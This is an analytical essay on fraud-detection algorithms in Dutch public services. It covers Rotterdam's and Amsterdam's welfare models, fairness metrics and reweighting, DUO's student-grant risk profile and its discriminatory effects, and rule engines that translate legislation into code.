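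Readers can ask such questions without an interpretable model, however. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that the city could have discovered the bias before launch by studying the model's indicators in light of how Dutch welfare policy has treated women and migrants. For this they needed only a list of the inputs, which a Rotterdam alderman had published in a letter in 2021. A short model would also show how much each input matters, which the list does not.

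Suppose Rotterdam had used ten readable features and everyone involved understood them. Most of the scenario of misread outputs would disappear. Officials could see why a person had a high score and disagree with it, and recipients could get an explanation short enough for a letter. They would still need figures on how often high scores turned out to be right, because no model's logic contains them.

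Poor data would remain in part. Unsuitable features would be in plain view, and somebody with the authority to remove them might do so. The selective labels would be as hard to see as before. A rule that adds a point for frequent contact with the municipality reads the same whether such people break the rules more often or merely get caught more often. For its planned successor, Gemeente Rotterdam treated these as separate problems. It intended to use "glass box" techniques so that it could explain individual scores, and to train the model only on investigations of randomly selected people. The second measure deals with the labels, and would do so equally well for an opaque model. (The city went too far in asserting that a model trained in this way is more effective than random selection by definition. It can still fail on new cases.)

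Using ten features instead of 315 would make complaints easier to write, but recipients would be just as afraid of losing their income. It also would not have led the city to tell anyone about the model. The objection therefore does not weaken that scenario.

An interpretable model would also leave the hazard of repeated investigation in place. If nothing in a person's life changes, a short scorecard gives her the same score every year, and does so more predictably than a large model. Understanding the model better would not have helped, because the project team already knew about the problem. In 2018 it warned in writing that the city would keep returning to people it had once suspected, that they would find it hard to shake off the label, and that a self-reinforcing loop could develop. It proposed separate models for repeat offenders and for people with no record of fraud. The team presented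 several of its ideas for improving the model to Testing and Monitoring, which was interested but did not think it was the right time to adopt them.

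## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an interpretable model built with care

Amsterdam began designing a model for welfare checks in 2019, while Rotterdam was still using its 500-tree model, and took nearly the opposite approach. The city chose a model that people can read, kept gender and nationality out of it, tested it for bias before using it, and asked benefit recipients for their opinion. Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) screened real applications for a few months in 2023. The city could not show that the model was free of discrimination, and the alderman responsible stopped it.

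Outsiders can follow this failure in unusual detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that little evidence exists on how public-sector AI behaves in daily use. Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists therefore wrote tests that the city ran on its own data, and the city shared only the totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, so small differences in the results deserve little weight.

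### The screening that the model was meant to copy

Smart Check dealt with new applications for assistance, whereas Rotterdam's model selected people who already received it. In Amsterdam a caseworker checks each application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones, about 7% of applications at the time, to the enforcement department. Investigators can then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to an interview or visit the home, sometimes unannounced. They may recommend rejecting the application or lowering the benefit, or may only ask for corrected paperwork. The investigation can delay the first payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article that MIT Technology Review produced with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

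The city thought a model could choose better. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher proportion of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, ahead of catching fraudsters. One internal document projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

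Smart Check would take over the caseworker's initial review. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, describes the steps that followed. An enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third, in the income department, made the decision. Staff received training and written instructions against automation bias. Applications without a flag went straight to the income department, which could still refer them to enforcement.

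The model thus replaced one action in the control structure. Investigators kept the same powers, and an applicant who qualified for benefits could still wait for her rent money while an investigator went through her bank statements.

### A sum of curves

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that learns one curve for each feature. The curve gives the number of points to add or subtract for every value the feature can take. The score is the sum:

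s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the applicant's features, f₁ to fₙ are the curves, and β₀ is a fixed starting value. The last part is optional. It contains terms for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a yes-or-no prediction, a standard formula converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

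An explainable boosting machine builds small decision trees one after another, as Rotterdam's method did. Rotterdam's trees could split on several features in a row, but this method trains its curves one feature at a time, in rotation, as *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes in an application to satellite images. It can therefore merge all the trees for "assets" into a single curve. The algorithm then looks for pairs of features that explain part of the remaining error and adds a limited number of them. Finally, it shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A contribution of +0.45 is thus 0.45 above that feature's average contribution in the training data.

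Suppose a model has three features and the curves give one applicant these values (all the numbers are invented).

| Part of the score | Applicant's situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +0.05 |
| Earlier assistance | Received it two years ago | −0.15 |
| Assets | €3,000 | +0.10 |
| Addresses on file | Four | +0.45 |
| Sum | | +0.45 |

A sum of 0.45 gives a probability of 0.61. Amsterdam flagged applications above 0.56, so this application would go to enforcement, and anyone can see that the four addresses caused the flag. If the model also had a pair term that subtracted 0.25 for this combination of assets and addresses, the sum would fall to 0.20 and the probability to 0.55, just below the threshold.

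Amsterdam's model had 15 features, including previous applications for benefits, total assets, the number of addresses on file, and information about income and housing. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Fifteen features form 105 pairs, compared with 49,455 in Rotterdam's model, so a small team could examine every pair.

Such curves can be hard to read. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a simpler type of pair term, argues that the curves and pair terms in models of this family often become too complex to audit. Applicants may understand them less well than specialists do. Tessa Cramwinckel, a researcher interviewed for *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), found that "explainable" usually means that scientists can explain an algorithm to each other.

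As with frequent contact in Rotterdam, even a simple curve cannot show whether applicants with four addresses make more mistakes or whether caseworkers were quicker to distrust them. The answer depends on the training data, which consisted of about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "worth investigating" or not. The city acknowledged that its staff had applied this label subjectively, and, as in Rotterdam, the cases were not a random sample.

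More than half of the training cases had the label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications. With training data like that, the model's starting value will be close to zero, which corresponds to a probability of about one half. An official who saw this value in the readable model and also knew the 7% figure would have had good reason to expect too many flags. The model does not contain that figure, so its readability made the hazard easier to notice only for someone who knew the figure from another source. Lighthouse Reports concluded after the pilot that the threshold had probably been too low.

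### Four measures of fairness

To test for bias, the city compared the model's flags with the judgement of human investigators and counted the errors for each group. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures from such counts. The figures below are for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
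| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of those who need no investigation does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken.

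Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so no group should face more of them than another. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it saw as a measure of efficiency that reflects little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

The choice is defensible, but it has a drawback that the table allows one to work out. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation. Dividing one by the other shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data needed no investigation, compared with 40% of the non-Dutch. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to the Dutch level of 13.7%. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then have been 13.7 / 40.3, or 34%, still well above the 26% for Dutch applicants. An honest foreigner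 would have remained about 30% more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch person, in a model that met the city's standard perfectly. (Both shares rest on the investigators' own labels, which may themselves be biased.)

Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict between such measures when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole and calls it mathematically guaranteed if groups differ in how often they warrant investigation. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed three of the four gaps in the table at once. The exception is the gap in the false discovery rate, which equals the false positive share divided by the flag rate. If two groups have equal false positive shares but the model flags one more often, their false discovery rates must differ.

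The law does not settle the choice either. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version on applications from the previous eleven months. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were right, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to flag people wrongly if they were not Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely if they had a non-Western nationality. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

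The analysts also ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city responded by reweighting the training data so that some cases counted for more than others. In an invented example, 20 of 50 Western applicants and 30 of 50 non-Western applicants have the label "worth investigating". If the label were unrelated to nationality, each group would have 25. Each labelled Western case therefore gets a weight of 25/20, or 1.25, and each labelled non-Western case a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. For cases without the label, the weights are reversed, with 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. In the weighted data, half of each group has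 the label, so the model is less likely to penalise features associated with a non-Western nationality.

With Amsterdam's weights, the model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants on the test data. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and officials decided to proceed to a pilot.

The journalists found that reweighting had the side effect of substantially widening the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also substantially widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the reweighted model could still discriminate against people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women.

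The curves show none of this. Comparing all 15 curves in the old and new versions would show exactly which had changed, but a reader would still need the outcomes for each group to know whether the change had made the model fairer.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. Accounts differ on the exact months and on the results.

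According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The bias had returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, describes a much more positive final evaluation by the city, in which the model seemed to outperform the old method, wrong flags had decreased, and the test for bias was inconclusive.

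The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing, because it rests on counts that the city supplied and agrees with what officials told them. The comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts, though. Lighthouse Reports write that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city did not have figures for both methods over the same period.

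"Inconclusive" may be the better word for the result on bias. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance almost one time in five. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed about 7,000 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

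Chance may also help to explain why the direction changed. The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality if the pattern it was meant to correct was weaker among the new applicants. But the difference between men and women also reversed, and the city had not tried to correct that one. The applicants of 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or investigators may have judged live cases differently from test cases. Lighthouse Reports considers the decline in performance hard to attribute to any one cause.

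Whatever the cause, nobody could have found it by reading the model, because the model did not change between the end of testing and the start of the pilot. The city discovered the problem by continuing to count errors after launch. It could have done the same with an opaque model, since the journalists' audit needed only flags, outcomes and group membership.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might be treating them unfairly. In late November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated the project's cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for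 the consultancy Deloitte.

The public description of Smart Check is out of date. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### The recipients' council and the case against screening

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*), an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed the project long before it had any results. Consulting such a body was unusual. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who worked on public-sector algorithms in the Netherlands and found that citizens were "structurally absent" from decisions that affect fairness.

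City staff presented the plan in late 2021 and explained the variables, the bias tests and the changes in working methods. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It objected to variables such as year of birth, saying that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It considered the whole approach disproportionate because the city would process every applicant's personal data to find fraud in only about 3% of applications.

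Readability and openness had the most effect on the first objection. Council members could discuss individual variables because the city had explained them, and the developers then removed age and reduced the number of inputs. A list of variables might have been enough for this, but the list was short because the model had few inputs. The second objection proved well founded. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

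The third objection does not depend on the model's quality. The council's figure fits the city's own numbers. If caseworkers flag 7% of applications and fewer than half of the investigations find anything, investigators find problems in less than 3.5% of applications. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application and sent too many innocent people to the investigators, so a better selector would reduce the intrusion. The two sides disagree about what to compare the model with. A somewhat less biased model looks like progress over biased human screening, but it looks like an expensive way of continuing a bad practice if the alternative is a welfare office that trusts applicants more and investigates less. De Zwart, who also advised the city to stop in November 2023, thought the city had not shown the algorithm to be useful or necessary enough to justify the risk of automating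 unequal treatment.

De Koning doubted that the council would have agreed to the plan, whatever its design. He is probably right, but this does not count against the council. The city had asked its members for advice on how to profile applicants, and they were answering whether it should profile them at all. Amnesty International has since gone further and called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*, in the magazine Binnenlands Bestuur).

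Stopping Smart Check returned the work to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. In a later letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city cannot entirely prevent bias because everyone is biased. A second person checks each decision on an application, and the city planned to supplement checks based on suspicion with random ones to find out how much bias influences the selection.

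De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Such a model could be trained on equally poor data and make just as many mistakes, but a person flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

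## Dutch student grants: a risk profile with three rules

The Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants in the Netherlands, used a much simpler risk profile than Amsterdam's. From 2012 to June 2023 it scored students by their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents' home. Officials chose the criteria and the points without machine learning, and the profile fits on two pages of tables. The profile still contributed to discrimination for which the government has apologised.

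Students who live away from their parents get about €2,000 a year more in grants, so some register at an address where they do not live. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, a state secretary calculated in 2011 that this cost the treasury tens of millions of euros a year. According to Amnesty International's November 2024 briefing *Profiled Without Protection*, a change in the law then gave DUO the power to visit homes and impose fines. DUO also no longer had to prove that a student lived with her parents, only that she plausibly did not live at her registered address.

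### How the score worked

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the full calculation:

score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ is a factor for the type of education. R₂ comes from a table that combines five age groups with nine distance categories. R₂ ranges from 120 points for a student aged 15 to 18 with the same postcode as her parents to 5 points for a student over 25 who lives more than 50 kilometres from them. R₃ adds at most 30 points for certain mismatches between the ages in DUO's records and those in the municipal register. DUO called a score of 80 or more "very high risk", 60 to 79 "high" and 40 to 59 "medium", and had two lower categories.

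A student of 23 or 24 who lives three kilometres from her parents has an R₂ of 55. If R₃ is zero, her score depends on what she studies.

| Type of education | R₁ | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 61 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Medium |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Medium |

The student in the first row would score 90 if she lived 800 metres from her parents and 12 if she lived 60 kilometres away. Anyone with the tables can check such a score in a minute.

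### From a score to a fine

A DUO employee went through the students in each region in order of their score and chose whom to check, also considering facts outside the profile. Employees were more inclined to visit students who lived with a relative, shared a small home with many people or had a long journey to school. Living close to one's parents, which had already raised the score, also counted in favour of a visit. Employees passed over students who lived alone, were married or lived in student housing.

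Outside inspectors then visited students' addresses unannounced, about 24,000 times between 2012 and 2022. They could ask a student to open cupboards or show clothes and medication, and if nobody was in, they could question the neighbours. DUO used their report to decide whether the student lived there. If it concluded that the student did not, it reduced the grant to the rate for students living with their parents and reclaimed the difference. It could add a fine of up to 50% of that amount, or 100% for a repeat offence.

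Mohammed Elazizi, one of five former students whom Amnesty International interviewed, had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors visited four times during the day, when he was often out at his internship or driving a taxi. Three neighbours told them that they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed €1,269.60 and fined him €634.80. A court upheld the repayment because he had no "irrefutable evidence" that he lived there, but cancelled the fine because a punishment requires stronger proof. Another student, Maureen, was out when the inspectors came. Most of her belongings were at her mother's house because she was about to leave for an internship in Curaçao. DUO ordered her to repay €3,500 without first asking for her explanation.

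In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is DUO withdrawing the grant of a student who does live at her registered address. The low standard of proof made this error likely for any student the inspectors visited, however DUO had selected that student. The profile and the staff who used it determined which students faced this risk.

### Neutral criteria with unequal effects

A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Holstege and colleagues cite a case in which Spanish pension rules disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of those workers were women, so the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination. A government can justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If the rule disadvantages an ethnic group, the European Court of Human Rights requires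 "very weighty reasons".

DUO's profile contained no information on origin. But according to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), 22% of the students with an out-of-home grant in 2014 had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. These students made up 63% of recipients at vocational levels 1–2, where the profile applied a factor of 1.2, and 13% at universities, where it applied a factor of 0.8.

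Distance had a similar effect. Students with a non-European background made up more than 40% of those living within a kilometre of their parents, but 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. These students were older on average, and older students received fewer points, which only partly offset the other two effects. The published shares imply that the profile rated 28% of students with a non-European background as high or very high risk, compared with 14% of all others.

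The points table does not show this disparity. To predict it, a reader would also have to know where students of different origins live and what they study.

### What the rules did and what staff added

DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit to measure the disparity at each stage. The statistics office CBS combined DUO's records with its own data on where students and their parents were born, and supplied only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. The main data cover 298,882 students, of whom 248,649 received the grant on 1 February 2014 and 50,233 on the same date in 2019. The 2019 group consists mainly of vocational students because new students in higher education lost the grant in 2015.

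| Stage | Students, 2014 | Non-European background, 2014 | Non-European background, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22% | 39% |
| High or very high risk | 42,800 | 36% | 38% |
| Home visit | 2,810 | 63% | 69% |
| Misuse, according to DUO | 1,240 | 86% | 76% |

In 2019 the profile treated the two groups less equally than the overall figures suggest. Among students who received a score, the audit's counts imply that the profile classified 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34% of the others. If DUO did not know where a student's parents lived, the student received no points and went into a separate category, "unknown". This often happened to students born outside Europe, which is why the overall figures look almost equal.

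The audit's figures also suggest that manual selection more than tripled the disparity that the rules had created. In 2014 staff selected 5.6% of the high-risk students and about 0.4% of everyone else. (The counts by risk category add up to 3,180 students, presumably because some visits never took place.) If staff had applied these rates regardless of origin, they would have selected 1.9% of students with a non-European background and 1.1% of the others, a ratio of 1.7. The actual rates were 3.7% and 0.6%, a ratio of about 6.

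This estimate may slightly overstate the staff's contribution, because they worked from the top of the list, and within the high-risk group the highest scores belonged disproportionately to students with a non-European background. But the order of the list cannot fully explain why such students made up 74% of the high-risk students whom staff selected. Even among students at vocational levels 1–2 who lived within a kilometre of their parents, a group with some of the highest scores, the share was only 57.5%.

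Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) emphasised that students of non-European descent received more visits even if their risk was low. In the audit's low-risk group, they were 1.8 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be selected in 2014, and 4.2 times as likely in 2019. The 2019 figure is based on only about 60 selected students, and the "low-risk" group includes everyone with fewer than 60 points, so some of them were in DUO's medium category. Students of non-European descent were more likely to be selected in both years, however, and a low score can hardly have been the reason for these visits.

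Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but did not investigate what caused the disparity in manual selection. The work instructions are a plausible cause, because staff were told to leave out student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live (NL Times, *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*, 2024). Amnesty International adds that current tenants often choose new housemates by interview, which makes it harder for students from ethnic minorities to get a room.

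The audit's counts imply that DUO established misuse in 60% of its 2014 visits to students with a non-European background, but in only 17% of the others. In 2019 the figures were 51% and 32%. A defender of the staff could cite these figures in support of their selections. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in the first group mostly to excessive checking, but that does not explain why each visit was more likely to produce one. Perhaps staff did recognise suspicious cases, or perhaps inspectors and neighbours were less inclined to believe these students, and the low standard of proof turned their doubts into findings. The auditors could not examine the visits themselves, and DUO's random samples were too small to compare the groups. However, students with a non-European background were three times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit in which inspectors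 found nothing wrong.

### Looking for bias without data on origin

Agencies often cannot run such an audit because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, therefore tested a tool that searches for unequally treated groups without data on anyone's origin.

The tool starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly takes the group in which risk ratings vary most and splits it into two groups of similar students. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has a share of high-risk ratings no lower than the original group's. An algorithm that searches for differences will always find some, so the researchers set aside a fifth of the data to check that the differences were not due to chance.

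For 2014 the tool produced three groups. One had 35,042 students, including many vocational students and many who lived near their parents, and half of the group had a high-risk rating. In a group of 56,354 university students, only 3% had such a rating. The researchers used the CBS totals to estimate that 41% of the first group and 10% of the university group had a non-European background.

The test shows that the method works, but it added little to what people already knew about DUO. The researchers gave the tool the same three characteristics from which DUO calculated the score, so it could only rediscover the rules. The points table already showed that vocational students living near their parents scored high, and the link with origin still came from CBS. The tool would be more useful for an opaque model, or for finding groups that suffer many mistaken flags, which a points table doesn't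 show. For DUO, the outcomes needed for that second use existed only for the 3,179 students whom staff had reviewed. The researchers stress that people with legal expertise must decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### Why the profile lasted so long

DUO understood the profile because its own staff had helped to write it. The criteria came from a 2010 workshop with the education ministry, municipalities and other agencies. The consultancy PwC, which investigated the system for the ministry, found no documented analysis behind them. According to Amnesty International, which draws on PwC's report, the developers relied on experience and on whether the profile seemed logical to them.

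One of their arguments was that younger and vocational students more often live with their parents. This may be true, but it is weak evidence of misuse among students who claim to live elsewhere. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 vocational students live at home and say so, and the other 100 claim the higher grant, 4 of them falsely. Of 1,000 university students, 300 live at home and say so, and the other 700 claim the higher grant, 28 of them falsely. Vocational students are nearly three times as likely to live at home, but 4% of claims for the higher grant are false in both groups.

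The government tested the profile before introducing it. In 2011 a pilot identified misuse in 41% of cases, up from 28% in an earlier pilot, and the minister called the profile adequate without comparing the result with random checks. DUO reviewed the process every year until 2017, but only its costs and benefits. Neither DUO nor the ministry looked at outcomes by origin. No one evaluated the inspectors' methods either, although more than 6,000 students objected to decisions and one in five of them succeeded.

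PwC counted four clear warnings between 2010 and 2023 that DUO did not handle with enough care, some of them about vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. In 2017, and again in 2021 after a request from parliament, officials checked whether the profile used race. They found only age, education and distance in it, and concluded there was no problem. In 2020 DUO accidentally revealed the email addresses of 28 other students to a student under investigation. He noticed that nearly all of them had non-Dutch surnames. His lawyer raised the possibility of bias, and DUO replied that its criteria were objective. Courts took the same view. When DUO told one court that it used education because vocational students more often live at home, the judges found this "not unreasonable".

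In all these cases a readable profile gave false reassurance. People looked for a forbidden criterion, found none and stopped looking.

Students had less opportunity to find the problem because DUO never gave them the full list of criteria. Its standard explanation from 2022 left out the type of education and most of the criteria for manual selection. Most of the ten lawyers who spoke to Amnesty International did not know a risk profile existed until journalists wrote about it in 2023.

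If everyone had fully understood the three rules, the bias in the scores would have been easier to notice, at least for people who also knew how education and housing differ between ethnic groups. But the larger disparity from manual selection and the low standard of proof would have remained.

### Apology, compensation and the dispute over profiling

In June 2023, journalists reported that of 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. Algorithm Audit says it began its investigation because of this report. The minister stopped the use of the profile that month and ordered DUO to select students at random.

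The government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024. In October a district court annulled a decision against a student because DUO had selected her in a discriminatory way, which made the evidence from the home visit inadmissible. The minister had argued that the selection did not affect what inspectors found. On 11 November 2024 he announced that the government would reverse all decisions based on the system since 2012, refund the money and cancel the fines. He expected this to affect about 10,000 people. Holstege and colleagues put the cost of the plan at €61 million.

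The ministry still wanted to select students by risk, and began working on a new approach in September 2024, though without concrete plans for a profile. Its main argument was efficiency. DUO established misuse in 38.9% of the cases it selected in 2014, compared with 3.6% in a random sample. At those rates, random selection requires about 28 checks to find one case of misuse, 27 of them on students who have done nothing wrong, while DUO's method required fewer than three.

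The comparison covers the profile and manual selection together, so it does not show that the three rules were useful. It also counts every finding of misuse as correct. After the switch to random selection, DUO established misuse in only 0.54% of checks. Students in higher education had regained the grant in September 2023, which may explain part of the drop. DUO had also begun to let students provide information between the visit and its decision. If this second change caused much of the drop, many of the earlier findings were probably mistakes.

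Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit, but it cannot prevent an inspector from judging some students more harshly. In October 2023 the minister announced a pilot in which students could send in documents before a visit, and DUO could then cancel the visit. This would reduce the harm from a mistaken selection, whether DUO selected students at random or with a risk profile.

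In June 2026 a state commission advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services, and cited DUO as an example. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission warned that filtering citizens by characteristics such as postcode, education or income can easily lead to unlawful discrimination. Under that advice, DUO could not use a profile like the old one again, even with better evidence for its criteria. It could still check students at random or act on specific signs that a student did not live at the registered address.

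## A benefits rule engine in a Dutch municipality

Some Dutch municipalities use a benefits rule engine called Avola when residents apply for social assistance. Its rules come from legislation, whereas DUO's officials devised their three criteria themselves. Avola uses these rules to assess whether applicants are entitled to support, not whether they seem suspicious. It gives advice on eligibility, and a caseworker decides.

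The tool doesn't learn from past cases, so it cannot have the selective-label problem found in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. But *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an entitled applicant could miss out on a benefit. It also lists "opaque decision logic" as a hazard, which is surprising for a rule-based tool.

### From statute to rules

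A rule engine is a program that stores rules separately from the rest of the software, often in tables, and applies them to the facts of a case. The documentation of Dienstverleningsplatform, a platform that Dutch municipalities share, describes such an engine as a question-and-answer service, in which another program sends the details of an application and immediately gets an answer. Avola is a "no-code" engine, which means people can enter the rules without programming.

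Suppose a law grants a supplement to residents with an income below €1,400 a month and assets of at most €7,500, unless they are full-time students. A decision table for this law needs four rows.

| Income below €1,400 | Assets at most €7,500 | Full-time student | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Entitled |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not entitled |
| Yes | No | – | Not entitled |
| No | – | – | Not entitled |

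A dash means the answer makes no difference. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations. The first two rows cover one each, the third covers two and the last covers four, so the table is complete. Software can verify this and will apply the table in the same way every time.

Software cannot check that the column headings mean the same thing as the terms in the law. "Income" could be income before or after tax, in the month of the application or averaged over three months, with or without a partner's earnings. "Assets" may or may not include a car, and they have to be counted as of a particular date. Somebody must settle these questions before the engine can run, and the answers often end up in the data field definitions, where a person reading the table will not see them.

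*Catala* (2021), a paper that presents a programming language for legislation, reports that French agencies divide this work between two departments. Lawyers set out their interpretation of the statute in a detailed specification, written in ordinary language. Programmers then turn the specification into code, often without looking at the statute. An outside company, Bizzomate (now part of Ciphix), developed Avola, and legal experts check the coded rules.

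Avola gives caseworkers much more information than the ID and score that Rotterdam's officials received. According to *Assess assistance application*, the Leiden region's public description of Avola in the Algorithm Register, the tool produces a report that shows its advice, how it applied the legislation, and which data decided the outcome. The entry also states that the municipality systematically checks the rules and accepts no errors in them, and that only incorrect information can therefore cause wrong advice. Rotterdam's register entry on Avola, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, gives nearly the same assurance.

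### Where the translation goes wrong

Research on legal software gives good reason to doubt that assurance. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn a short passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The passage lists three kinds of debt that survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, child support and similar family obligations, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". One person can have all three, so a correct tool must consider each separately.

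Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan, and built this into their tools. Other tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so a user who also had student loans might never learn that a court could cancel those loans.

The law students generally understood the passage but failed to pass on much of what they understood. They wrote outlines or flowcharts for their partners, and several of these omitted what should happen to a person with more than one kind of debt. The programmers treated the outlines as authoritative, even when the law students later corrected them aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool.

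The phrase "undue hardship" caused a different problem. American courts interpret it using two standards, both of which leave the judge some discretion. Five of the six mixed teams replaced the courts' standards with something stricter that was easier to code. Many of the law students used the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people above it. Similar distortions could occur with the Participation Act, the Dutch law that governs social assistance. The Municipality of Kerkrade's *Rules for assistance and help with work* acknowledges that the Act has many strict rules that do not always fit real life, and a tool that made them stricter would add to the problem.

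None of the participants noticed the errors in their tools. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, but none of the six law students were. The tools were short; one participant counted four yes-or-no questions and about ten possible outcomes. The participants could read every line, but they missed the errors because finding them required knowledge of bankruptcy law as well as of the code.

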